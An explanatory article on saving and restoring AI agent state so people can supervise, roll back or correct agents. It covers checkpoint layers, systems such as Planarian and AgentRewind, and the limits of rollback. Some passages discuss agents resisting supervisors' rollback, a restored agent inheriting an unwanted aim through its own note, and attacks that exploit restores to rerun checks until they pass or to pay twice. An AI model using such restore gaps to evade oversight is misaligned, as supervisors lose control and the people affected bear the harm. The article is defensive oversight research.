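# Saving and restoring the state of AI systems for human oversight

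## What does it mean to save and restore the state of an AI system?

Saving the state of an AI system means copying the information that determines what the system will do next. Restoring it means putting that copy back so that the system continues from the point at which it was saved. Programmers have done both with ordinary software for decades, mostly to recover from crashes. AI systems now work for hours with little human attention, and saving and restoring their state also helps people supervise them. The supervisor (the person or organisation in charge) can stop a system, examine what it was doing, undo part of its work or return it to an earlier version. How well this works depends on what the copy contains.

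Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its customer database. At 10:00 the company's software saves a copy of the agent's state. At 10:20 the agent wrongly marks 4,000 active customers' accounts as closed, then writes a report on the change and emails those customers about it. An employee notices and restores the agent to the 10:00 copy at 10:30. This removes the report, but the emails have already been sent, and the change remains in the database, which is on a separate server. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a smaller case of this kind, in which a data-cleaning agent updates a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Reverting only the report leaves the local files inconsistent with the database.

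### Model, context, harness and tools

An agent, in the field's current usage, is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools. The model itself only turns text into more text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, assembles the text the model reads (the context) and carries out the actions specified in the model's output (the tool calls), such as running a command, editing a file or querying a database.

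Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds before the model writes its final message.

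Codex sends the whole history with every query, so the server that runs the model need not keep anything from one query to the next. Bolin calls such requests "stateless". The model holds no information about the current job between steps. Everything that distinguishes the database agent at 10:20 from the same agent at 10:00 is outside the model, in text, files and running programs, which ordinary computers can copy.

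*Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a hosted service built on this separation. The service stores a log of everything that has happened outside the harness, and it runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment separate from both. When a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

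### The layers of state

The model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they encode the model's general abilities. They usually stay fixed while an agent works. Some experimental systems adjust them during a task, which makes saving and undoing harder. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting state, that nobody can delete a fact from a matrix of weights the way one deletes a row from a table.

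The context holds the instructions, the conversation so far, and the earlier tool calls with their results, and it changes at every step. Because a model can take in only a limited length of text, harnesses compact a long history by replacing it with a summary. There may then be two histories, the full log on disk and the shortened one that the model reads, and a faithful copy of the agent needs the shortened one. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for testing agents, uses a harness that saves the exact sequence of messages after compaction, because that sequence cannot be rebuilt from logs and workspace files alone. The person who saves a context also cannot always read all of it. Codex histories include some of the model's reasoning, and the product of compaction, in an encrypted form that only OpenAI's servers can read.

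For each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model reads, it computes intermediate results called keys and values, which the serving computer stores in a KV cache to avoid computing them twice. *SARP* (2026) explains that these results depend only on the token and the tokens before it, so the same opening text yields the same results with the same model and configuration. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) therefore classes the cache as transient memory. If the cache is lost, the machine can rebuild it from the context, but this takes extra computation. *SARP* cites a measurement in which 95.7% of the input tokens in traces of Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were already in the cache. According to *Capture the lifecycle* (2026), the cache for a context of 258,000 tokens takes up 93 GB in the model GLM-4.7, so a serving system may move it to cheaper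 storage while an agent waits for a tool and load it back later. *PatchKV* (2026) also calls this checkpointing, but its purpose is to save computation, and it doesn't give a supervisor a way to undo anything.

Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code starts every session by loading the first 200 lines or 25 KB of a memory file, whichever comes first. Such long-term memory can affect later actions in ways that are easy to overlook. Ding and colleagues give the example of a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher. Suppose the database agent notes at 10:22 that customers without a recent order count as closed. If the restore leaves that note in place, the agent may well make the same mistake again. Researchers have mostly studied how to use stored state and have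 paid much less attention to reversing it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored state and 27 offer any mechanism for rolling it back. They describe their collection as a scoped map of the field, so the ratio is a rough one.

The workspace is the set of files that the agent reads and edits. Running processes are the programs it has started, such as a local server or a half-finished import script. They hold data in the computer's working memory, so a copy of the files does not include them. According to Anthropic's documentation on sessions, when someone resumes a Claude Code session, a background command that ended with the old process does not restart, and the agent finds only a note that the command never finished.

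Permissions determine what the agent may do, through accounts, access tokens and approvals. Unlike with the other layers, a supervisor may not want the old ones back. If the company withdraws the agent's write access to the database at 10:28, restoring every permission from 10:00 at 10:30 would give that access back. *Agent libOS* (2026) presents a design for an agent runtime that, when starting a new run from a saved one, checks each saved grant against the current ones and drops any that someone has revoked. Permissions can also appear in the context as plain text. For example, Codex inserts a message that lists the folders the agent may write to. Restoring that message brings back only the description, and the rules that the sandbox enforces still determine what the agent can do.

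Everything else is the outside world, including the database on its server, the messages in customers' inboxes, and whatever people have decided after reading them. No checkpoint of the agent holds any of it. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, the product cannot checkpoint actions on databases, other remote services or deployed software. Ding and colleagues keep such "external commitments" separate from the agent's internal state, but argue that each should remain traceable to the internal record that authorised it.

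### Checkpoints and the recovery boundary

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a saved copy of some or all of a system's state at one moment. Restoring the system means returning it to that saved state. This is called a rollback when the aim is to undo what happened after the checkpoint.

Few checkpoints cover every layer. The recovery boundary separates the state a checkpoint covers from the state it leaves out, and its position varies widely between products. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts twelve checkpoint systems for agents into three groups. Frameworks for building agents, such as LangGraph, save the conversation and the progress of the work but not the files. Coding agents such as Cline save the project files, and a Cline user can restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, a provider of cloud sandboxes, saves a whole sandbox, including its files, working memory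 and running processes. Some research systems combine these approaches. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves each copy of the workspace with the context from that moment, and its recovery boundary is the edge of the workspace folder.

Wu and colleagues also put the idea in formal terms. They treat an agent system as a set of components, each with a state of its own, and write *K* for the components that a checkpoint covers. A restore at time *t<sub>r</sub>* then produces this configuration:

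$$\hat{X} = \big( (s_i)_{i \in K} \oplus (\rho_j)_{j \notin K},\; W^{t_r} \big)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the saved state of a covered component, and *ρ<sub>j</sub>* is the state of an uncovered component after the recovery, whether it kept running, restarted or was restored from another source. *W* is the state of the outside world at the moment of the restore. These states can come from different times, so the combination may never have existed before. Even with a perfect checkpoint, where *K* includes every component and there are no ρ terms, the agent's state is from 10:00 and *W* is from 10:30.

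A change outside the recovery boundary, such as a sent email or a payment, is an external effect. Restoring the agent does not undo it. Sometimes a new action, called a compensating action, can reverse it, as a refund reverses a payment. The boundary is partly a matter of choice. *Business Arena* includes its entire marketplace in the boundary by saving the database along with the agent, which is possible because the marketplace is simulated and the experimenters own all of it.

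Two further operations start from a checkpoint. A fork begins a separate run from it and keeps the original. Claude Code, for example, forks a conversation by copying the history into a new session and leaving the old one unchanged. A replay runs the system again from the checkpoint to study what it does. Replay is less dependable than restoring, and *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from errors, treats the two separately. After each restore, its software compares tool outputs, database values and digital fingerprints of the state with the recorded ones before the model acts. A replay can still diverge, for example at a command that depends on the network, or because language models usually pick each token by a weighted random draw. If the database agent is restored to 10:00 and left to run, it might make the same wrong change at 10:20, a different one, or none.

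Developers also use the word "checkpoint" for a saved set of weights, which is a version of a model. Restoring a model version means replacing the current model with an older one, and it is a separate operation from restoring an agent. For example, a saved Claude Code session lets the conversation continue on the model it was using, but the session file contains the conversation and not the weights, which stay with Anthropic. Restoring the database agent to 10:00 removes the wrong change from its context but does not change whatever tendency in the weights produced the mistake. Going back to last month's model might remove that tendency, but it would not help the 4,000 customers.

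### The database agent after the restore

Suppose that the company's 10:00 checkpoint covers the agent's context and its whole sandbox, including files and processes. This is more than the products that Wu and colleagues describe typically save. Suppose also that the agent sent its emails through a small script, which was still running at 10:30.

| Layer | Between 10:00 and 10:30 | After the restore |
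|---|---|---|
| Weights | No change | The same model takes up the job again |
| Context | Grew to include the bulk change, the report and the emails | Back to 10:00, with no trace of the three |
| KV cache | Grew with the context | Of use only for the text up to 10:00; the machine can recompute the rest as new text arrives |
| Long-term memory | The agent added its note about closed accounts | Gone if the notes lie in the sandbox, still there if a separate service keeps them |
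| Workspace files | The agent wrote the report | The report is gone |
| Running processes | The agent started the mail script | The script is gone; programs that ran at 10:00 run again |
| Permissions | The company withdrew write access | Depends on the design; a careful one leaves the access withdrawn |
| Outside world | 4,000 wrong records, 4,000 emails | All still there |

The company's agent now has no record of a change that is still in force. The report might have told the staff which records to correct, but it was lost in the rollback unless somebody had copied it elsewhere. Some designers avoid this by deliberately keeping some of the evidence outside the recovery boundary. Guo and colleagues return the files, the processes and, where possible, the remote data to the earlier point, but they leave the agent's context as it is and append a notice of the rollback, so the agent still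 knows about the failed attempt. *Agent libOS* preserves its records of external effects through a restore.

### Two origins

Most of this vocabulary comes from fault tolerance, the branch of computing concerned with systems that keep working when parts of them fail. The model that Wu and colleagues use builds on work by K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport, who showed in the 1980s how to record a consistent overall state of several computers while they run and exchange messages. Researchers in the field also recognised early that a computer cannot take back what it has already sent out. They call this the output commit problem, and *ACRFence* (2026) classes an agent's irreversible actions under it. Fault tolerance methods assume that the state before the crash was sound, which is less certain with an agent. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) observes that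 a consistent snapshot can still contain a document that failed its checks, or a plan whose assumptions no longer hold.

The second origin is AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers worried that a machine might resist being switched off, since it is unlikely to achieve its goal once it has stopped. They asked how to build one that would "suspend itself safely to disk" when someone pressed a button, without objecting to the button or trying to prevent anyone from pressing it. The field calls a system corrigible if it does not resist being stopped, corrected or changed by its supervisors. Fault tolerance never had to address this problem, because a crashed web server does not resist being restored.

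The two traditions also differ in who does the saving. The 10:00 checkpoint was an automatic save, which the company's software made by a fixed rule, regardless of what the agent was about to do. *AgentRewind* also saves automatically, at every step, and the agent only asks which earlier points it could return to. Planarian, the system that Guo and colleagues built, offers the snapshot as a tool that the agent can call, which makes an agent-triggered save possible. This is useful because the agent often has the best information about which step comes next and can save just before a risky one. But the agent presumably did not recognize the bulk change at 10:20 as risky, or it would have held back. And an agent with aims that its supervisors would want to stop has a reason not to leave them a way back. It is therefore unclear whether supervisors can rely on a safeguard that the agent must trigger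 when the agent itself is the source of the danger.

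## How is a running agent's state captured and put back?

The three kinds of checkpoint (framework state, workspace files and whole sandboxes) cover different amounts of the agent's state, and the more a checkpoint covers, the more resources each save takes. Much of the recent engineering work tries to make broad checkpoints efficient enough to save after every step.

### Framework state

LangGraph represents a job as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a query to the model or a tool call, and the program runs the nodes in rounds called supersteps. If a developer has enabled snapshots, LangGraph saves one at the end of every superstep, as Wu and colleagues describe in *Safe to Resume?*. The snapshot holds the messages, the intermediate results and the list of nodes due to run next, and is stored in an ordinary database. To restore the agent's state, the application loads the latest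 or an earlier snapshot and runs the graph from there. Everything after that point runs again, including tool calls that already had an effect.

CrewAI, a similar framework, saves a checkpoint after each completed task by default. Developers can set it to save more often, such as after each reply from the model. A restored run skips tasks the checkpoint records as complete.

These saves are small because they consist mostly of text, but they leave out files and running programs. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had solved in an undisturbed run and crashed each run once at a random point. When they restored only the conversation, 6% of the runs still solved the task if the recorded actions were replayed, and 28% did if a live model carried on from the crash. Restoring the files as well raised the success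 rate to 48% in the replay but only to 34% with the live model. They explain that a live model may notice that something is missing, try to repair it and disturb the run further. Starting again from the beginning solved every task, but the median run took 1.55 times as long with the live model and 1.81 times as long in the replay.

Command-line work depends heavily on installed packages and background programs, so an agent that only drafts documents would probably recover better than a command-line agent if only the conversation were restored.

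### Workspace files

Cline, Hermes, Claude Code and similar agents save the project files, and many of these agents use a hidden Git repository to do so. Git, the version-control program most programmers use, stores identical file contents only once, so a new snapshot needs space only for the files that changed. The hidden repository is separate from the project's own Git history, so the agent's checkpoints don't mix with the programmers' work.

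By default, Cline saves a snapshot of the files after each file change or terminal command. It links each snapshot to a position in the task history so it can later restore the files and the history to the same point.

The harness for Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, can save a checkpoint before it runs a file-writing tool or a terminal command from a list of destructive ones, such as `rm` or `mv`. It makes at most one checkpoint per folder in each turn of the conversation. According to the company's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the feature is off by default because most users never roll back and the stored copies take up space.

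A list of commands is a weak guide to what will change. In the command-line runs that Wu, Chang and colleagues recorded, 60% of tool calls were shell commands, and the effects of most of those commands weren't clear from their wording. A command like `python cleanup.py` might delete a folder, start a server or print a line. It isn't on the Hermes list, so it doesn't trigger a checkpoint by itself.

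A restore in Hermes has four steps:

1. The harness checks that the chosen snapshot exists.
2. It saves the current state, so that the user can reverse the rollback.
3. It puts the files back. By default it skips any file that no longer matches what the agent last wrote, which protects edits that the user has made by hand.
4. It removes the last turn of the conversation, so that the agent's context matches the restored files.

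The same documentation lists several gaps. Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB and folders with more than 50,000 files. If a snapshot fails, the tool runs anyway. Hermes also takes no checkpoints when the agent's commands run inside a container, which is a common way to confine an agent. A supervisor who relies on this feature should therefore check that the checkpoints exist, not just that the setting is on.

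### Whole sandboxes

A copy of the files leaves out running processes. *Waypoint* (2026), a checkpoint tool from Columbia University's DAPLab, captures them along with background jobs and the state of the terminal session.

One way to capture a running agent's state is to copy the whole virtual machine it runs in, a simulated computer with its own operating system. When an application calls E2B's snapshot function, E2B briefly pauses the virtual machine, which it calls a sandbox, copies its files and memory, and lets it continue. Restoring a snapshot starts a new sandbox rather than rewinding the original, and the same snapshot can start several.

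The other way is to copy individual programs. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), a Linux tool, writes the memory, open files and network connections of a group of processes into image files, and can later rebuild the processes from those images. The images record which files a program had open but not their contents, which need a separate snapshot.

The saved files and the saved program state must come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that rolling back only the files leaves a running program with data in memory from files that no longer exist on disk, while rolling back only the program leaves it with outdated information about files that have since changed. Careful designs therefore save between tool calls, when no command is half finished.

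Full copies are slow. When Dong and colleagues ran E2B's software on their own server, a save took 1.07 seconds on average and a restore took 0.42 seconds. The delay grows when many agents share a machine. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that 64 simultaneous CRIU copies of 1 GB each took 47 seconds, while the median turn in their runs lasted 3.34 seconds. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, saving everything after every turn made the work take up to 3.78 times as long. By contrast, a snapshot of the files took at most 22 milliseconds even under heavy load.

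### Saving only what changed

File snapshots are fast because of copy-on-write. A file system stores data in small blocks, and a copy-on-write file system takes a snapshot by marking the current blocks as frozen instead of copying them. If the agent later changes a file, the file system writes the new data to other blocks and leaves the frozen ones unchanged. A restore makes the frozen blocks current again. Suppose the database agent's sandbox holds 10 GB when a snapshot is taken at 10:00, and the agent then writes a 40 KB report. The sandbox and the snapshot together take up only about 40 KB more than the original 10 GB.

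Memory needs a different method, because programs change it constantly. Linux divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KB, and can mark each page that a program writes to. After one full copy, the next save needs to include only the marked pages. CRIU restores the memory by combining the latest copy with the earlier ones.

In recorded runs of an agent that repaired software, Dong and colleagues found that each step changed, on average, 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Their system, DeltaBox, saves only these differences. At each checkpoint it also makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process, which shares each memory page with the original until that page changes. To restore the agent, DeltaBox only has to start a new process from the duplicate. CRIU writes an image in the background, in case DeltaBox has to discard the duplicate to free memory.

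In tests of DeltaBox, a save took 10.83 milliseconds, all of it while the agent was waiting for the model's reply. A restore took 1.86 milliseconds from a duplicate and 9.29 from a CRIU image. Saving and restoring took 1 to 2% of the total running time, compared with 41.5% for E2B on the same recorded runs. Memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when DeltaBox kept every duplicate. DeltaBox also captures less than a copy of a whole virtual machine, because it leaves out files outside the task's own folder.

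Crab reduces the overhead by saving less often. It runs on the host computer, outside the sandbox, and after each turn it checks which files and processes have changed. Depending on the result, it saves the files, the processes, both or neither. More than three quarters of turns changed nothing that a recovery would need. In tests with one crash per task, every run recovered correctly and took at most 1.9% longer than a run without a crash. *Resume Means Resume (2026)*, a specification of how saved runs should resume, adds that Crab gives a restored agent stored replies for the actions it had already completed, so it doesn't repeat them.

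Researchers built these systems mainly for crash recovery and for training and search methods that try many alternatives from the same starting point. The systems also help supervisors, because low-overhead saves make it likely that a checkpoint exists from shortly before a mistake. Crab also doesn't require changing the agent or having it request a save.

### Planarian: undoing changes on remote services

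DeltaBox and Crab restore only the state inside the sandbox. Planarian, which Guo and colleagues presented in September 2026, also tries to reverse changes the agent made to remote services, and is the most complete design discussed here. Each Planarian checkpoint covers the files, the running processes and a position in the log of remote calls. It also includes a description of the saved state and notes on what happened in earlier runs that started from it.

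To save a checkpoint, Planarian waits for any running commands and remote calls to finish and holds back new ones. It freezes the sandbox's processes, copies their memory with CRIU and takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files. Then it records the current position in the log of remote calls and lets the processes continue. It marks the checkpoint as committed only when every part has succeeded, so a rollback never uses an incomplete checkpoint. Inspect, the UK government's AI Security Institute's software for testing models, similarly resumes a retried test from the latest committed checkpoint.

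The remote part depends on a proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the remote service and passes requests along. Suppose the database agent's bulk change at 10:20 goes through this proxy. The proxy turns the agent's single command into three:

1. The first command copies the current values of the 4,000 customer records.
2. The second is the agent's own command, which marks the accounts as closed.
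3. The third notes which records the change affected.

The database treats the three operations as one transaction, so either all take effect or none do. The agent therefore can't make the change without also leaving the information needed to reverse it. The proxy then logs the compensating action, which restores the old values of changed or deleted records and deletes new records.

At 10:30 the employee asks for a rollback to 10:00. Planarian stops the sandbox and runs the compensating actions for everything after the 10:00 position, starting with the most recent. The order matters when the agent has changed the same record twice. If an account went from "active" to "closed" and then to "archived", undoing the older change first would leave it at "closed" instead of "active". Once the remote data is back, Planarian restores the files and then the processes.

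Planarian does not rewind the agent's context, so the context still describes the bulk change as done. The harness appends a rollback notice, which also gives the current state of the environment and the outcomes of earlier attempts from that point.

A fork in Planarian copies only the local state into a second sandbox. If both sandboxes used the same database, each could disturb the other's work, so Planarian blocks the new sandbox from using the proxy when the service offers only compensating actions. Guo and colleagues say that forks could extend to databases that can create separate branches of their data, such as Neon and Dolt.

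Planarian would have repaired the 4,000 records in the example, which none of the sandbox checkpoints could do. It wouldn't have recalled the emails. The proxy rejects requests it can't make reversible, and the prototype can reverse only operations on SQL databases. But the agent sent its emails through a script inside the sandbox, and a script with network access could bypass the proxy. The method also assumes that nobody else changes the same data before the rollback. If a colleague corrected a customer's record at 10:25, the rollback might overwrite the correction.

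Guo and colleagues measured how much Planarian slows agents down by recording agents' actions and replaying them with and without it, saving after every tool call or database request. On nine system-administration tasks, Planarian added 1% to the completion time, while a baseline that made a full copy each time added 20%. On 16 software build and configuration tasks, Planarian added under 3% and the baseline added 59%. On 50 database tasks, where Planarian rolled back both the sandbox and the database, it added 3%.

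In another test, a search program tried several paths through nine system-administration tasks. Planarian spent a tenth as much time on snapshots as the full-copy baseline. But the whole job took only 9% longer with the baseline, because most of the copying happened while the agent was waiting for the model. Planarian's faster snapshots would matter more with faster models or more frequent saves.

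These replays measure the overhead of saving, but they can't show how often an agent or a user would notice a mistake in time and choose a good checkpoint. The game tests address this more directly, because a live model decided whether to go back. An agent with Planarian scored 15 times as high as one without it over 100 steps of a Mario game, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Part of the gain may have come from the pauses for each snapshot, since a version that saved but never rolled back also scored higher than the plain agent. Games are also easy to restore, because the checkpoint contains the entire game world.

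### AgentRewind: going back with a note

*AgentRewind* covers less of the environment than Planarian, restoring only the workspace folder. Unlike Planarian, it returns the context to the checkpoint along with the files.

The system records every model query and tool call, and commits the workspace to a separate Git repository after each one. When the agent concludes it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a short note on what it has learned, such as a hypothesis that turned out to be wrong. The harness then starts a new process, restores the files and rebuilds the context from the log without rerunning any commands. It adds the notes from this and all previous rewinds, and the agent continues.

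If *c<sub>k</sub>* and *s<sub>k</sub>* are the context and the files at checkpoint *k*, and *M* is the collection of notes, the agent resumes from

$$\big(\mathrm{Inject}(c_k, M),\; s_k\big).$$

Planarian would instead combine the restored environment with the latest context, *c<sub>T</sub>*, and add its note to that.

In one test case, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical image files and build a catalogue of sample images. It had to leave six deliberately damaged samples unchanged, but it ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote them with valid images. An agent that could only continue from there never recreated the original contents. One that started from scratch after each failure got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in 26 restarts. With *AgentRewind*, the agent went back to just before it built the catalogue, kept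 the repairs, read in its own note that the setting was destructive, and finished the task.

The main test used 82 long engineering tasks and GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI. Agents that could rewind completed 87.8% of the tasks. Agents that could only continue completed 62.2%, and agents that restarted with notes from their earlier failures completed 78.0%. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 51.2%, 33.7% and 43.1%, though the difference in task success between rewinding and restarting was not statistically significant.

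*AgentRewind* also introduces this set of tasks, in which later requirements depend on earlier ones and many routine operations are hard to reverse, so the tasks favour a system that can go back. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the gain over carrying on was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In both tests the agent received a signal from a checking program when its work had failed. An agent doing ordinary work often has no such signal, and the database agent at 10:20 had none.

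### What should the agent remember of the undone steps?

If the environment is rolled back but the agent's context keeps the undone steps, the context describes files and changes that no longer exist, and the agent may act as if they did. For example, the database agent might read that it has already written the report and not write it again. If the harness deletes those steps, the context matches the environment, but the agent loses the evidence that its plan failed and may well try it again.

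Existing systems differ in what the agent remembers after a rollback. Cline lets the user decide whether to restore the task history with the files. Hermes removes the last turn and leaves no note. DeltaBox restores the agent's process along with everything else, so the agent continues "entirely unaware of the rollback", as Dong and colleagues put it. Planarian keeps the old context and adds a correction, while *AgentRewind* deletes the undone steps and adds a summary.

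*AgentRewind* includes a test that separates these choices. With GPT-5.4 and the same 82 tasks, its developers switched off one part of the system at a time:

| Files after a rewind | Context after a rewind | Note | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored | Restored | Yes | 87.8% |
| Restored | Kept | Yes | 65.9% |
| Restored | Restored | No | 51.2% |
| Kept | Restored | Yes | 43.9% |
| The agent never rewinds | | | 62.2% |

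In this test, the worst result came from restoring the context but not the files. The agent then worked in a changed workspace with no record of most of the changes, which is similar to what happens when a framework restores only the conversation. Restoring everything without a note also did worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent repeated its mistake. The test ended a run after five consecutive failures on the same requirement.

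Keeping the old context, as Planarian does, was only slightly better than never rewinding. This is some evidence against Planarian's choice, but it comes from one model and one set of tasks, and Planarian's notes contain different information.

The dilemma concerns only what the agent reads. *AgentRewind* starts a new log file at each rewind and keeps the old one, so people can still examine the steps that the agent no longer sees. The note is more worrying when a supervisor rolls the agent back because the agent itself has gone wrong. In *AgentRewind*, the agent that made the mistake writes the note, and the restored agent receives it as a system message, which models usually treat as instructions, so a false conclusion or an unwanted aim could survive the rollback. A supervisor who wants the agent back as it was at 10:00 would have to leave the note out or write it themselves.

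## What can a restore not undo, and what can it break?

If an agent has emailed 4,000 customers to say their accounts are closed, they will still have that email even if the restore works perfectly. A restore can also cause new harm, because an agent restored at 10:30 to its 10:00 state has nothing in its context about the half hour in between.

### The output commit problem

A cash machine illustrates the output commit problem in fault tolerance. If the machine crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before a payment, its records still include cash it has already paid out. The usual solution is to delay each output until the program has saved enough information to recover the state from which it sends that output. If the program crashes later, it recovers to a point after the output, and its records match what the outside world has received.

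*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides recovery methods into those that use only checkpoints and those that also keep a log. In the second kind, the program logs the outcome of each unpredictable event and reuses those outcomes when it runs again, so it reaches the same state as before.

These methods suit crashes because nobody wants to undo the message. The employee at 10:30 wants to go back to before the agent sent the emails. A complete log could restore the agent to 10:20 with an exact list of the customers it emailed, but it wouldn't unsend any of the emails.

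*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus compensating actions, where these exist, for effects that have already happened. How much a compensating action achieves depends on what happened before it was taken. Planarian could set the customer records back to "active", and this would be a full repair if nobody had used the wrong values. But if a billing program had read the records at 10:25 and cancelled the direct debits of every closed account, correcting the records would not reinstate the debits.

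A sent email cannot be undone, so the company can only send a second one to correct it. Customers who read both learn that their accounts are open. Those who read only the first still believe their accounts are closed, and those who read only the second are puzzled by it. The company may well decide to send the correction anyway.

A compensating action needs permission, like any other action. *Agent libOS* doesn't offer compensation, but under its design, compensation would be a new operation with its own authorisation and audit record. In the example, the company withdrew the agent's write access at 10:28, so someone else would have to repair the database.

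*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers identify irreversible actions before deploying a changed agent and apply stricter controls to those actions. One such control is to delay the action. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite work in which agents made fewer irreversible mistakes when their external actions were held in a buffer to be checked. If the mail script had queued its emails until 11:00, the employee could have deleted them at 10:30. A buffer doesn't help when the agent needs the outside service's reply before it can continue.

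### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

A restored system combines saved state, state the checkpoint did not cover, and the outside world as it is now. For this combination to be safe, Wu and colleagues require "execution continuity", which means that everything relevant to security that the agent carries across the restore must fit one uninterrupted history of the job. Even if the checkpoint is a perfect copy, a restore can break this continuity in two ways. It can produce a combination that no uninterrupted run could have reached. It can also produce a combination that an uninterrupted run could have reached, but that allows a next step such a run would not, such as a second payment under an approval for one.

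They describe five failure modes:

- **Missing state.** The checkpoint leaves out something the agent depends on. An agent checks a configuration file and records it as valid, but the checkpoint covers only the record. After a crash, the file comes back from its original template, and the agent deploys a file that nobody has checked.
- **Inconsistent state.** The checkpoint's parts come from different moments. An agent repairs a security hole and tests the repair. If a restore brings back the conversation from after the test and the files from before the repair, the agent may submit the faulty files as tested.
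- **A changed outside world.** The saved state relies on a fact that is no longer true. An employee leaves the company after the checkpoint, and the restored agent sends confidential documents to the old list of recipients.
- **A different replay.** The agent repeats a step and gets another result. A release agent runs a random sample of tests and finds a defect, but crashes before it records the finding. After the restore, it draws a different sample, misses the defect and releases the program.
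- **A forgotten effect.** The restore deletes the agent's record of something it has done outside. An agent obtains a new access key for a cloud service, returns to a point before the request and obtains another. It then manages the second key, while the first stays valid and untracked.

Ordinary wording can make a saved state depend on the outside world. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in their runs whose meaning depended on the circumstances, including 222 uses of "now". After a restore, "now" refers to a different time. The researchers recommend that agents record the actual time, version or object instead.

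The fourth failure also lets an agent, or anyone who can trigger rollbacks, repeat a check until it passes. Suppose a random test catches a bad program 80% of the time. A single run has a 20% chance of letting the program through, but the chance that at least one of five independent runs does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

To measure how often these failures occur, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two collections of agent tests, TerminalBench and AgentBench, on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. In each execution, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and examined what had changed. Where a replay might differ, they ran the later steps three more times. The table shows the number of executions in which each failure appeared across both collections.

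| Failure | LangGraph (of 347) | CrewAI (of 347) | Hermes (of 347) | Cline (of 347) | E2B (of 347) | All (of 1,735) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Inconsistent state | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 489 (28.2%) |
| Changed outside world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 198 (11.4%) |
| Different replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 1,174 (67.7%) |
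| Forgotten effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 40 (2.3%) |

E2B copies the whole sandbox at one moment, so the first two failures never appeared there. Replays still diverged in half of its executions. Hermes and Cline often produced inconsistent states because they manage the files and the conversation separately. The five systems save at different points, so the figures are not a security ranking.

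The 2.3% figure for forgotten effects is weak evidence about agents that send emails or pay invoices, because most of the test tasks involved only local files, databases and simulated environments. The high percentages include many cases that would spoil a piece of work without opening a way in for an attacker, because Wu and colleagues counted a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. They also picked 30 of the failures and built an attack on each. All 30 attacks succeeded, though the researchers assumed that the attacker had supplied some of the agent's instructions.

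They also carried out three attacks in full. Hermes released a program as if it had passed its security check, although it still contained malicious code. Cline set up forwarding on a real mailbox when the user had authorised forwarding only for a test mailbox. An application built with LangGraph paid an invoice twice under one approval. None of the attacks altered a checkpoint or broke the restore function.

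Choosing when to save can't prevent forgotten effects on its own. Wu and colleagues tested 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, and caused a failure between the action and the save. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. These are not everyday failure rates, because the researchers timed every failure for the most damaging moment. To prevent such errors, the outside service has to help, for example by recognising a request that it has already carried out.

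### Why a restored agent does not repeat itself

A service can easily recognise a repeated request if it is identical to the first. Ordinary programs usually repeat requests exactly, but agents often don't, partly because of how language models generate text.

Developers can set the "temperature" to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token instead of choosing one randomly, as it normally does. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs still varied with the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs and the number of requests processed together.

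The remaining variation comes from rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can affect the result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU splits up its sums. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, the same prompt can therefore produce different outputs depending on which other requests are in its batch. The numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable, and every later token then follows from a different text.

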